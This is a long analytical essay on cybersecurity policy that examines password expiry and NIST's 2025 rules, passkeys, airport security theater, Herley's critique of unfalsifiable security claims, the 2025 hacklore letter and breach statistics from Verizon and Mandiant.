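Critics often go further and say that forced changes leave people less safe than no changes at all, because people respond by choosing simpler passwords or writing them down. Cryptosmith's *Password Expiration Considered Harmful*, an early critique, described searches of office desks that found written passwords near at least 4 percent of workstations, and near as many as 39 percent at sites that required regular changes. Searches are better evidence than asking people what they do, but 39 percent is the highest figure, and sites with strict rules may differ in other ways too.

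Habib and colleagues found little sign of this harm. They ran two surveys on Mechanical Turk and analyzed 356 responses about workplace passwords and 339 about attitudes. Whether an employer had an expiry policy, and how often it required changes, made little difference to how people managed their passwords. Only 10 percent said they had reused a password from another account at their last change. People whose passwords expired did not report more lockouts than others.

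The surveys also provided no evidence that expiry helps. Sixty-seven percent of respondents had modified their old password, often by capitalizing a letter or raising a digit by one, and the researchers estimated that only 24 percent had chosen a completely new one. Yet 82 percent agreed that expiry made an unauthorized login less likely. Habib and colleagues think people come to believe advice they hear often, even when there is little evidence for it.

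People were describing their own habits, so their answers may understate bad ones. Zhang and colleagues could not settle the question because their records included no passwords from a similar system without expiry. The claim that expiry weakens passwords therefore remains doubtful.

The case for repealing expiry rules does not depend on whether they weaken passwords, because they can still take more time than they are worth. An earlier NIST survey of 4,573 Department of Commerce employees, cited by Habib and colleagues, estimated that a 90-day policy took each employee 12.4 hours a year. The employees had nine work passwords on average, so that comes to about 20 minutes per change if all nine expired on schedule. This seems high, but even a quarter of that time would be about three hours a year for every employee.

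### What NIST now forbids and requires

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published new password guidance in 2015, and NIST largely followed it when it completely rewrote its own in June 2017, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. The 2017 version advised against regular password changes but did not prohibit them. Microsoft dropped expiry from its recommended Windows 10 security settings in 2019. Slashdot's *Should Companies Abandon Their Password Expiration Policies?* quotes Microsoft as saying that recent research had called the practice into question.

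In July 2025 NIST turned its advice against password expiry rules into a prohibition. The rules by Temoshok and colleagues apply to people logging in to federal systems over a network, except national security systems. Other organizations may adopt them voluntarily.

| Subject | NIST's rule since July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Character types | Sites must not require a mixture. |
| Regular changes | Sites must not require them, but must force a change if there is evidence that somebody has compromised the password. |
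| Length | Sites must require at least 15 characters if the password is the only factor, and at least 8 if people also use a second factor. |
| Blocklist | Sites must reject commonly used, expected or compromised passwords and tell the user why. |
| Failed logins | Sites must allow no more than 100 consecutive failures before disabling the password. |
| Password managers | Sites must allow them. |
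| Storage | Sites must salt passwords (add a random value to each one) and hash them with a method that makes guessing expensive. |

These rules shift most of the work from the user to the site, which counts failed logins, keeps the blocklist and protects the password file. The user still has to create a long password, but only once unless somebody steals it, and a password manager can do that for them.

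The numbers in the rules also reflect explicit trade-offs. NIST set the limit at 100 failed attempts to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering a locked account. For a six-digit code, 100 guesses give a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Under a much lower limit, typing mistakes or a malicious stranger could easily lock a user out. Temoshok and colleagues likewise advise against a very large blocklist, because the limit on failed attempts already stops an online attacker after the most obvious guesses, and a longer list would mainly frustrate people trying to choose a memorable password.

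NIST seems right to prefer length, but people can meet its 15-character minimum as predictably as a complexity rule, for instance by typing a short password twice. A blocklist will catch only the popular passwords, so the others may still be easy to guess.

### Old rules and new methods

Not everyone followed NIST. Habib and colleagues noted in 2018 that two prominent standards, the payment card industry's data security standard and the international standard ISO/IEC 27002, still recommended regular password changes. An organization that must satisfy a card-industry auditor can't drop a rule just because NIST has. Habib and colleagues also surveyed people about their workplace passwords, and 51 percent had to change most or all of them regularly, although the wording of the survey may have attracted people with such rules. Herley and Dinei Florêncio had earlier found that 20 percent of the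 75 websites they examined required regular changes.

NIST also wants sites to rely less on passwords. Sites at its second assurance level or higher must require more than a password and offer at least one login method that resists phishing. Federal agencies must require their staff and contractors to use such a method.

A passkey is one way to meet this requirement. It consists of a private cryptographic key, kept on the user's device or in their cloud account, and a matching public key held by the website. When the user logs in, the site sends a random number. The user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the number. The site then checks the signature with the public key. The private key works only with the web domain it was created for, so a fake site cannot capture a login and reuse it. A thief who steals the site's keys cannot use them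 to log in, and the user has nothing to memorize or replace every 90 days.

Passkeys have weaknesses too. Many synchronize through a cloud service so that people can use them on a new phone, so somebody who breaks into the cloud account may be able to copy the private key. People can also share passkeys, and people on lower incomes are less likely to own a device recent enough for some login methods. NIST bars synchronized keys at its highest level of assurance but allows them at the next level down if the cloud service encrypts the keys and protects access with a second factor.

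Some devices can supply a signed statement of who made them and how they protect keys, and an agency could refuse any passkey without one. NIST advises against this for services open to the general public. Few consumer products provide such statements, and Temoshok and colleagues warn that people whose passkeys were refused would probably fall back on methods that are easier to phish, such as codes sent by text message.

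## What is security theater, and is it ever worth having?

Security theater consists of measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. For example, most of the workers whom Habib and colleagues surveyed believed that password expiry protected them, though there was little evidence that it did. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *Security Theater*, traces the term to *Beyond Fear* (2003), where Schneier writes that some countermeasures provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality."

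Schneier has since defined security theater in different ways. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), he defined it by its purpose, as security designed mainly to make people feel more secure. In *Beyond Security Theater* (2009), he defined it by its effect, as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security at all. A measure can fit one definition but not the other, because one meant to calm the public may still stop the occasional attacker, and one that officials introduce in earnest may stop nobody.

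Schneier's best-known example of security theater is the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after the September 11, 2001 attacks with no bullets in their guns. Frightened people want their leaders to do something, and leaders often respond by guarding against a repeat of the last attack. Schneier thinks this is unwise because it works only if someone has guessed the next plot. The United States has five million commercial buildings, and nobody can guard them all against every tactic. He would rather pay for intelligence and police work, which can stop a plot whatever its target. This is how British police caught a group planning to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, but voters seldom see such work.

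### Feeling safe and being safe

Schneier explains in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008) that people can feel secure when they are not, and be secure without feeling it. Security theater changes only the feeling, so its effect depends on whether people are secure and whether they already feel secure.

| Actual risk | People feel safe | People feel afraid |
|---|---|---|
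| Low | They are right, and theater adds nothing. | They worry needlessly, and theater can calm them. |
| High | They are overconfident, and theater makes this worse. | They are right to worry, and theater may lead them to drop their guard. |

Schneier thinks the feeling of security and the reality usually match. They diverge when people have too few examples to learn from or when emotion clouds their judgment. If a new burglar alarm is useless, people will soon see it in the crime figures. But if a country buys an antiterrorism system and has no attacks before or after, nobody can tell whether the system worked.

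### What undercover tests found at airports

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, in November 2001. According to *Everything We Know About Security Is Wrong* (2007), TSA chief Kip Hawley used Schneier's term "security theater" to describe confiscating cigarette lighters, and ended the practice because a terrorist could set off a bomb with small batteries instead.

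In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried banned items past airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* says officials confirmed the figure to CNN. International Airport Review cites an ABC source who put the failure rate in a later round of tests at around 80 percent.

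A real attacker would probably do worse than the investigators. Good Morning America quotes John Pistole, then head of the TSA, telling Congress in 2013 that such testers were "super terrorists" who knew the agency's procedures exactly. But tests can be too easy. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a government audit which found that screeners did much better when local TSA staff ran the tests than when outside contractors did. The 2015 results therefore show that checkpoints were bad at finding things experts had hidden, but not how often they would have caught an amateur.

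Deterrence depends on what an attacker expects. Someone who believes that screeners catch half of all bombs may give up, even if the screeners catch only one in twenty. This deterrent should have weakened once the news reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, yet no wave of airliner bombings followed. The most likely explanation is that few people were both willing and able to bomb an airliner, although the TSA has also changed its equipment and procedures since then.

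The best evidence for deterrence comes from the 1970s. In Rahmanan's *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026), the aviation professor Jeffrey Price points out that the government began screening all passengers in January 1973, and that hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, also agreed with the United States in February 1973 to prosecute or return them. Still, the fall was so steep that screening probably had some effect.

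Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements in airline security since 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. Price replied that passengers might not realize a hijacking was under way, and that attackers might bring guns or explosives instead of knives. Locked doors don't stop bombs, so there is still a case for some screening despite Schneier's criticism. His objection to particular rules, such as taking off shoes, is stronger.

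### The shoe rule

After Richard Reid tried to detonate bombs in his shoes on an American Airlines flight in 2001, US screeners began checking shoes, and the TSA made removal a formal rule in 2006 (Travel Weekly, *It's official*). From 2013, passengers in PreCheck, which costs about $78 for five years, could keep their shoes on (Axios, *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot*, 2025). Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the rule for everyone in July 2025, crediting new technology and several layers of screening (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025).

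Later tests cast doubt on whether the shoe-removal rule was only theater. WTOP (2026) reports that a classified audit, which included undercover tests, found that TSA scanners could not screen shoes effectively. The department's inspector general sent Noem an urgent letter about the checkpoint tests in August 2025, seven weeks after the rule ended. In April 2026, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that the TSA bring the rule back.

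If the scanners can't check shoes while people are wearing them, X-raying the shoes let screeners find things they would otherwise miss. Schneier still says that it made nobody safer, because a bomber can hide explosives somewhere else. In November 2009 he gave a brassiere as an example, and six weeks later a man tried to bomb an airliner with explosives in his underwear. But a rule that forces attackers to use a more awkward hiding place may make some of them fail, so the shoe rule probably provided a little protection.

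### Mueller and Stewart's calculation

Even a real defense can cost more than it is worth. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart assessed the whole increase in US domestic security spending after 2001. The formula used by Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, is

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × share of risk removed.

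The extra spending came to $75 billion a year, with $50 billion from the federal government, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from state and local governments. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already removed half the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percent. They considered this generous, and they left out many costs, including about $10 billion a year in passenger delays.

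Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks that the spending must counter each year to break even:

attacks per year = cost ÷ (losses per attack × share of risk removed).

For attacks that would each do $100 million of damage, this is $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 a year, which is more than four a day.

| Losses from one attack | Attacks needed to break even |
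|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (upper estimate for the 2005 London bombings) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11, 2001) | about 1 a year |
| $5 trillion (nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal) | 1 every 30 years |

The 45 percent figure is questionable. Mueller and Stewart define the probability as the chance of a successful attack if the government had added no new measures. That baseline already excludes half the original risk, so cutting another 45 points of the original 100 removes 90 percent of what is left. Using 90 percent halves every number in the table, but the spending would still have to counter 833 attacks a year of $100 million each, or more than two a day.

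The table also treats each size of attack separately, whereas the spending guards against all of them. Suppose that without the spending, the country would suffer a London-scale attack every year, a September 11 every 20 years and a nuclear attack every 300 years. Preventing 90 percent of those losses would be worth about $28.5 billion a year, well under half the cost. Over half of that benefit comes from reducing nuclear losses, and if a nuclear attack were likely every 60 years, that part alone would justify all the spending. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who fears this should pay for measures specifically against nuclear terrorism.

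They accuse officials of neglecting probability. The Department of Homeland Security often scored potential targets out of 100, with up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and up to 20 for the likelihood of attack. A target with no chance of being attacked could therefore score 80 and outrank one that scored 50 for vulnerability and consequences and the full 20 for likelihood.

Even if security spending as a whole isn't worth the cost, some individual measures may be. Suppose that the shoe rule delayed two million passengers a day by 20 seconds each, and that their time was worth $20 an hour. The delay would cost about $80 million a year, so the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 billion attack every 12 years. It could do that if some bombers need to hide explosives in their shoes, but not if they can all easily hide them elsewhere.

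In a later study of aviation security alone, Stewart and Mueller found that police, PreCheck, visible patrol teams and dogs were worth their cost. They found that air marshals and the officers who watch passengers for suspicious behavior were not worth their combined cost of nearly $1.3 billion a year.

### In defense of theater

Schneier himself defended security theater after visiting friends and their new baby in a hospital. Every baby wore an ankle bracelet that set off an alarm if someone carried the child out of the maternity ward. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in every 375,000 births, and hospital education programs had since reduced the risk. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers when staff took their babies away for tests. Since the mothers' fear was much greater than the danger, he thought this was a good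 reason to have them.

The bracelets may not be theater. There were about ten or eleven abductions a year among four million births. If bracelets cost $1 per birth and stopped every abduction, each one prevented would cost less than $400,000, which most people would consider cheap. At $50 per birth, each would cost nearly $19 million, and the bracelets' value would depend more on the comfort they give.

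Fear also causes harm that reassurance might prevent. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that 2,300 more people died on US roads by the end of 2003 because fear of flying and the inconvenience of extra screening led travelers to drive. If the soldiers with empty guns persuaded some travelers to fly instead, they may have saved lives. Schneier thought deploying them was probably the right decision. But theater that slows passengers down can have the opposite effect. One study estimated that airport delays and costs caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year by leading people on short trips to drive.

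Security theater reassures people only while they don't notice that the measure is ineffective, and the measure may remind them of a danger they had forgotten. Schneier argued in 2009 that asking the public to report all suspicious activity mostly makes people more fearful, and that leaders would do better to show calm.

A visible patrol that discourages attackers makes people safer, so it is not theater, although deterrence is often offered as another defense of theater. It is hard to tell whether a patrol has this effect. Attacks that screening prevented are not easy to count, as Price says, but anyone who claims that their number justifies the cost has to estimate it first. In an article for the Cato Institute, Mueller describes a 2017 government audit that criticized the TSA for being unable to evaluate how far its security measures deterred attacks.

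### Telling theater from a weak defense

Four questions help to distinguish a weak defense from an empty one:

1. Which attacker does the measure stop, and at what point in the attack?
2. What would that attacker do instead, and how much harder would it be?
3. Has anyone independent tried to beat the measure without warning the staff?
4. What result would persuade the people in charge to drop it?

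If nobody can answer the first question, the measure is probably theater. If the attacker has an equally easy alternative, the measure is little better than theater. A measure that hasn't been independently tested may still be useful, but its supporters don't have much evidence for it.

Companies often use checklists to show regulators or customers that they follow security rules, and one checklist can include both security theater and real defenses. For example, an item may ask whether guards check visitors' photo ID. Schneier complains that nobody has explained how verifying that someone has a photo ID makes a building safer, since an intruder can carry one too. The check becomes a weak but real defense if the guard compares the name with a list of expected visitors, because an intruder must then impersonate one of them or find another way in.

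Another item might be whether the company vets employees before giving them badges. Vetting could keep someone with a known record of violence out of restricted areas, and recruiting an accomplice with a clean record would be harder. But the rule helps only if people enforce it. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that the TSA failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite security notices that should have disqualified them. Auditors found this by looking at what had happened to the badges, and would have missed it if their checklist had covered only whether a vetting rule existed.

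A completed checklist may still protect the company legally. Schneier makes a similar point about the hospital, which might need its bracelets as a defense if a grieving mother testified against it in court. The legal benefit is real, but it helps only the institution, not the people the measure is supposed to protect.

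## Why do security rules pile up and rarely get removed?

US airports made passengers take off their shoes for 19 years, and many organizations made staff change their passwords for far longer. One incident or one researcher's demonstration can lead to a new security rule, but removing a rule may take decades. Critics give two main explanations. Herley argues that no evidence can show that a security measure is unnecessary. Security economists argue that the people who impose a measure often bear neither its burden nor the losses it should prevent.

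### Claims that nobody can refute

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) starts from the premise that a break-in shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. An attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for 15 years without trouble, but somebody could still guess it.

Let Y be the set of passwords that will never lead to harm, and X the set that follow some rule, such as having at least eight characters of several types. People who defend the rule may be making either of two claims.

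| Claim | In set notation | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is sufficient for security. | X ⊆ Y | A password that obeys the rule and leads to harm |
| The rule is necessary for security. | Y ⊆ X | A password that breaks the rule and will never lead to harm |

A single break-in can refute the claim that a password rule is sufficient for security, but nothing can refute the claim that the rule is necessary. That would take a password that breaks the rule and is known to be secure, and no observation can show that a password is secure. Herley calls such claims unfalsifiable, a term from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is not scientific if no conceivable event could refute it.

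When a new attack shows that existing security measures are not sufficient, defenders add another. No observation ever shows that an old measure was unnecessary, so measures added by mistake stay and the list keeps growing.

Rewording the claim doesn't help. Saying that harm "can" happen without the measure is true but uninformative, since anything the measure doesn't make impossible can happen. Calling the measure a "tip" or a "best practice," as two prominent sources of password advice did, asserts nothing. Herley points out that officials defend mass surveillance and weakened encryption with similarly unfalsifiable claims, and the same logic applies to claims about AI.

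### Demands that nobody can meet

Using a different password for each account is enough to stop a thief who steals passwords from one site from using them on another. Advisers treated this as necessary, telling people that they must never reuse a password and that every password must be strong and random.

Herley, drawing on earlier work with Florêncio and van Oorschot, worked out what this would require of someone with 100 accounts. He assumed passwords of 40 random bits each, which means that each is one of about a trillion possibilities. The person must remember the passwords and also which one belongs to which account:

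100 × 40 + log₂(100!) ≈ 4,000 + 525 = 4,525 bits.

That is like memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

If every rule on a list were necessary for security, any secure system would follow all of them at once, so the rules could not conflict. Rules that are each sufficient for security can conflict, even if each is achievable alone. A list that is impossible to follow in full is therefore one of the few things that can show that some rule on it is unnecessary, although it doesn't show which, and a determined absolutist could reply that nothing is secure. In practice, password managers have made unique passwords feasible by remembering them for users.

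Even a small security question can be hard to settle. Most sites mask passwords, displaying dots as the user types. In June 2009, a proposal to stop doing this set off a fierce argument among security bloggers. Herley's slides, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, quote Schneier agreeing with the proposal on June 26 and then writing on July 3, "So was I wrong? Maybe. Okay, probably."

Masking passwords protects people from somebody looking over their shoulder, but it also hides their typing mistakes. Supporters and opponents of masking could each describe a situation in which their choice was better, but neither side had said what result would prove it wrong. A large website could have made progress on the question by unmasking the password field for a random half of its users for a year, then comparing hijacked accounts and failed logins between the two groups.

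### Making the claims testable

A claim becomes testable when it includes a time period. Nobody can refute the claim that somebody will eventually guess a six-character password, but a year of data could refute the claim that one in a hundred of these passwords will be guessed within a year. If a million accounts with short passwords go a year without a takeover, we can be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below about three in a million, though this doesn't prove the accounts are secure. Most people deciding whether to lengthen a password need to know that rate, not whether the account will be safe forever.

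Another way to test a rule is to compare people who follow it with people who don't. A simple comparison can mislead, because careful people tend to follow other advice too, but randomized trials avoid this problem. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot complained in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that common advice on passwords, certificate warnings and suspicious links had not been tested in such trials. Sites also stored passwords only in scrambled form, a security measure that made it hard to see whether character rules led people to make less predictable choices.

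Security specialists sometimes argue that their field is special because attackers adapt. Herley and van Oorschot answer that biologists and soldiers also face adversaries, and that beliefs need testing whether or not the subject is passive.

A trial that finds no difference does not always settle the matter. Herley gives three reasons:

- Some measures work only after another has failed. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless the ship sinks.
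- Attackers may be ignoring a weakness only because an easier route is open.
- The attack may be too rare. If it catches one person in a million each year and a measure halves the risk, a trial with ten million people in each group should produce about ten victims in one and five in the other, a gap that chance alone could easily create.

A security rule whose benefit is too small to detect among millions of people can't justify taking much of each person's time, unless the harm to each victim is enormous.

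Herley's remedy for all three is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship sinks. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague a condition, because after any null result the defender can say that the attacker wasn't motivated enough. In a 2017 IEEE interview, *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, he advised people to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong.

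A rule can be removed when it has a stated purpose, because people can test whether it serves that purpose. Password expiry lost support partly because researchers found that it often failed to lock out a thief who knew the old password. A rule can also be dropped because it is too burdensome, even if nobody has shown it to be useless. Herley thinks the danger of unnecessary rules is greatest when the burden recurs, as with rules that take up users' time every day. An unnecessary mathematical analysis wastes effort mostly once.

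Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, is more hopeful about progress. He agrees that nobody can guarantee the security of a large software system, but argues that security knowledge can grow through counterexamples, as it does in science and mathematics. His examples include seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof about its 8,700 lines of code, including a proof that it kept information confidential. Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes. The proof did not cover timing, so researchers learned that confidentiality also required timing that did not depend on secrets.

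Böhme wants researchers to make a deliberate routine of looking for a flaw that gets past a defense, repairing both the system and the method that missed it, and starting again. This is a good answer to the claim that security research makes no progress. But the routine corrects only claims that a defense is sufficient, which Herley already accepted could be corrected. Each round adds a requirement, and no step prompts anyone to remove one.

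### Who pays for a bad rule

Testing a rule takes effort, so someone needs a reason to do it. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson made an early version of the argument about incentives that he later set out with Moore. He opened with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security than European banks.

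The difference in spending helps explain why useless measures survive. American banks paid for both the defenses and the fraud, so they lost money on any measure that stopped no fraud. A bank that could pass its fraud losses on to customers had much less reason to check what its security budget achieved.

Anderson found a similar problem inside companies. Managers often buy products they know are second-rate, because choosing a big-name supplier makes them less likely to lose their jobs when something goes wrong. Company lawyers praise this as "due diligence." The same incentive discourages managers from removing rules, because a manager who scraps a pointless one gets little credit but may be blamed if a break-in follows.

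In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore updates Anderson's argument by dividing the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2023 according to who usually has to pay. Where banks and other intermediaries were usually liable, as with card fraud and phishing, losses came to $628 million, or about $1,600 per report. Where the victims were usually liable, as with investment scams and fake invoices, losses came to $11.5 billion, or about $38,000 per report.

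These figures exaggerate the effect of liability. Investment scams involve larger sums than card fraud regardless of who pays, and victims who get their money back may report no loss. Banks may also be most willing to accept liability for the frauds they can control. The cash-machine case is better evidence because, as Moore notes, British and American banks used quite similar technology. But even a bank that covers all fraud losses does not pay customers for the time they spend on security, so liability alone won't remove rules that burden only users.

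### The hacklore letter

On November 24, 2025, a group of security professionals tried to retire six pieces of security advice. Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo, organized the campaign and called such advice "hacklore," a blend of hacking and folklore. *An Open Letter* (2025) addresses the public, employers, journalists and policymakers, and concerns ordinary people and small businesses, not those at high risk. More than 80 people signed it, including Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*.

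| Advice | Why the signers reject it |
|---|---|
| Avoid public WiFi | Large-scale attacks are "exceedingly rare," since modern products encrypt traffic. |
| Never scan QR codes | There is no evidence of widespread crime from scanning itself; the danger is a scam at the other end. |
| Never charge from public USB ports | There are no verified cases of harm to everyday users, and modern phones ask before they transfer data. |
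| Turn off Bluetooth and NFC (the short-range radio used for contactless payment) | Attacks are extremely rare and usually need special equipment, closeness and an unpatched device. |
| Regularly clear cookies | It does little for security and doesn't stop modern tracking. |
| Regularly change passwords | There is no evidence that it reduces crime, and it often leads to weaker passwords. |

The signers want people to spend their limited time instead on updating their devices, using more than a password to log in, choosing strong and unique passphrases, and using a password manager.

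Most of their reasons are claims about what has happened, so a verified case or a crime survey could count against them. In that respect they are better than a flat "never." But the letter contains no figures and cites no studies, either against the old advice or for the new. Its claim that forced changes weaken passwords is also stronger than the evidence supports, since Habib and colleagues found little sign of it.

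The advice about USB ports has the clearest history. Researchers demonstrated "juice jacking," an attack on a phone through a charging port, at a hacker conference in 2011. In 2013, others built a charger that secretly installed a malicious app on an iPhone within a minute. The FBI's Denver office and the Federal Communications Commission warned the public in April 2023, but Snopes found that neither gave figures or explained why it was repeating the warning. One of the 2011 researchers told Krebs on Security (2023) that he knew of no public account of a malicious charging kiosk in actual use.

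Victims of juice jacking, in which charging a phone infects it, might not know how the infection happened, so a lack of known cases is not conclusive. Charging is a normal use of a phone, so if it lets in malicious software, the phone has a flaw that its maker should fix. EFF suggests better questions, such as which flaw the attackers are using and when the manufacturer will fix it. It says reports of juice jacking never include these details, usually because they repeat earlier reports that lacked them.

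A newer experiment weakens one of the signers' reasons. *Juice Jacking*, in Communications of the ACM, describes ChoiceJacking, a 2025 attack in which Austrian researchers built a charger that imitated the user's taps and approved the data transfer itself. It worked on 11 devices and extracted files from two that were locked. Most manufacturers are patching the flaws. An engineer quoted in the article still considers the attack impractical because it mostly needs an unlocked phone, the user may see the screen change, and someone would soon notice if criminals used it widely.

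Another specialist in the article agreed that there were no confirmed cases but said he wouldn't complain if "a little paranoia" kept people away from strange ports. Schneier was similarly unconvinced by the warning in *FBI Advising People to Avoid Public Charging Stations* (Schneier on Security, 2023), but he carried a data-blocking adapter for chargers he found suspicious. Caution is reasonable for someone who already owns the adapter, but a public warning takes up the attention of millions of people, some of whom may do less about phishing as a result.

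Other critics object that the signers neglected privacy. Low Entropy's *The Hacklore Letter and Privacy* accepts the letter's case on WiFi, USB ports, Bluetooth and passwords, but not on cookies and QR codes. A restaurant's QR code is usually posted in only one place, so opening the link reveals where the customer is, and a company that runs menus for many restaurants can build a record of a person's meals. Thieves have also put their own stickers over QR codes on parking meters to collect the payments. Lord replies that privacy is outside the campaign's scope, and that the same scam could equally reach people by other means. This is a fair defense of scanning codes, but drivers still need advice to check where they are sending their money.

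Some objections have the form that Herley described. In *The Letter*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one participant argued that the small number of Bluetooth attacks so far doesn't mean there couldn't be any. That is true, and no number of years without attacks could refute it.

The most serious challenge came four days after the letter, when an Australian court sentenced a man to seven years and four months in prison for crimes that included running fake WiFi networks. The police announcement *WA man jailed for stealing intimate material* (AFP, 2025) explains that his equipment copied the names of networks that nearby devices already trusted, so they connected automatically. A web page then asked people to log in with an email or social media account, and he kept the passwords. Investigators found evidence of this at three airports and on domestic flights.

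The case shows that criminals do exploit public WiFi, though one offender is not enough to disprove that such attacks are "exceedingly rare." The police recommended a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts a device's traffic, but that would not have protected people who typed their passwords into the fake page. The police also advised people to avoid networks that ask for such details, which would have worked, as would a login method that resists phishing, which the signers recommend.

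Lord had some success. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026) reported that the FCC had taken down its page on juice jacking. But the FCC's tips for international travelers, dated the day after the letter, included new advice to test a public network by deliberately entering the wrong password. Several news outlets had also revived a March 2025 TSA warning about airport chargers. Lord found it odd that the agency that controls what enters the secure part of an airport would tell travelers to protect themselves from the equipment there.

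The old advice was still circulating in August 2026, when the technology site Gotta Be Mobile published *Why You Should Never Plug Your Phone Into a Public USB Charging* (2026). In November, Evans (2026) told readers in *Is it actually safe to charge your iPhone at airport USB ports?* that a random port was probably fine but that the risk was "not zero," which is true of any port.

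## How do real breaches begin?

The signers of the hacklore letter called some attacks "exceedingly rare" without giving figures. Figures do exist for break-ins at organizations. They are relevant to the case against absolutism, which depends on the claim that most harm comes through a few ordinary routes, such as stolen passwords, fraudulent messages and unpatched software, and very little through the exotic attacks researchers demonstrate at conferences.

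A standard source is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the 19th edition of an annual study by the American telecommunications company. Verizon combines records from nearly a hundred organizations, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers, with its own investigations and publicly disclosed cases. It classifies every case in one vocabulary covering the attacker, method, target and harm. An incident is any event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorized party. This edition covers more than 31,000 incidents between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025, of which more than 22,000 were breaches.

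### The first step

When Verizon compares how attackers get in, it excludes breaches that employees caused by mistake or by abusing their own access. These breaches are ordinary too. Mistakes, most often sending information to the wrong person, account for about 8 percent of all breaches.

That leaves about 20,000 breaches. A second set of figures comes from *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The report's percentages cover only the cases in which investigators could identify the first step.

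| First step | Verizon, 2025 edition | Verizon, 2026 edition | Mandiant, 2025 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 20% | 31% | 32% |
| Using stolen credentials | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Pretexting or voice phishing | no separate category | 6% | 11% |
| Using another group's earlier break-in | no separate category | no separate category | 10% |

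Exploited flaws lead Verizon's list for the first time. Credential abuse fell by nine percentage points, but three of those points come from a change in categories. The 2026 edition lists pretexting separately. In pretexting, the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, for example by phoning a help desk and posing as an employee who needs a new password. Many of these calls end with the attacker logging in normally, so Verizon would previously have counted some of the breaches now listed under pretexting as credential abuse. Under the old categories, the share for credential abuse would have been 16 percent instead of 13.

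The ranking also covers only the first step of a breach. Stolen credentials played a part at some stage in 39 percent of the breaches, more than any other method Verizon compared, because intruders who get in through a flaw often use a stolen password to go further.

A change in the sample makes the rise in exploited flaws harder to interpret. For the 2026 edition, Verizon collected far more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, and a single campaign often uses one flaw against hundreds of victims. If 2,750 of the 20,000 breaches came from such campaigns and all began with a flaw, while the rest began with one 20 percent of the time, as in the previous edition, the overall share would be 31 percent even if attackers' habits had not changed. The level of about 31 percent is more believable than the jump, since Mandiant's figure is nearly the same. Exploits have also led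 Mandiant's list for six years running, which is another reason to doubt that 2025 was a turning point.

### Known flaws and zero-days

If nearly a third of breaches begin with a software flaw, "use a good password and don't click on links" is incomplete advice for an organization. The rise may also weaken the claim that mundane attacks dominate, depending on the kind of flaw. Failing to patch a published flaw is an ordinary failure. A zero-day, which attackers use before the vendor has a fix, is closer to the unknown attack that absolutists worry about. Verizon's 31 percent includes both kinds.

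Organizations often leave known flaws open to attackers. Verizon's patching figures come from scans of more than 13,000 organizations for flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws attackers are known to have used, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In 2025 the organizations fully patched only 26 percent of the catalog flaws they had, down from 38 percent a year earlier. They partly patched 58 percent and did nothing about 16 percent. The median time to finish patching a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days.

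The median organization also had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11. Each year from 2022 to 2025, organizations left 60 to 70 percent of cases open a week after detection, however much they had invested in patching. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploits more to this backlog than to attackers' use of AI.

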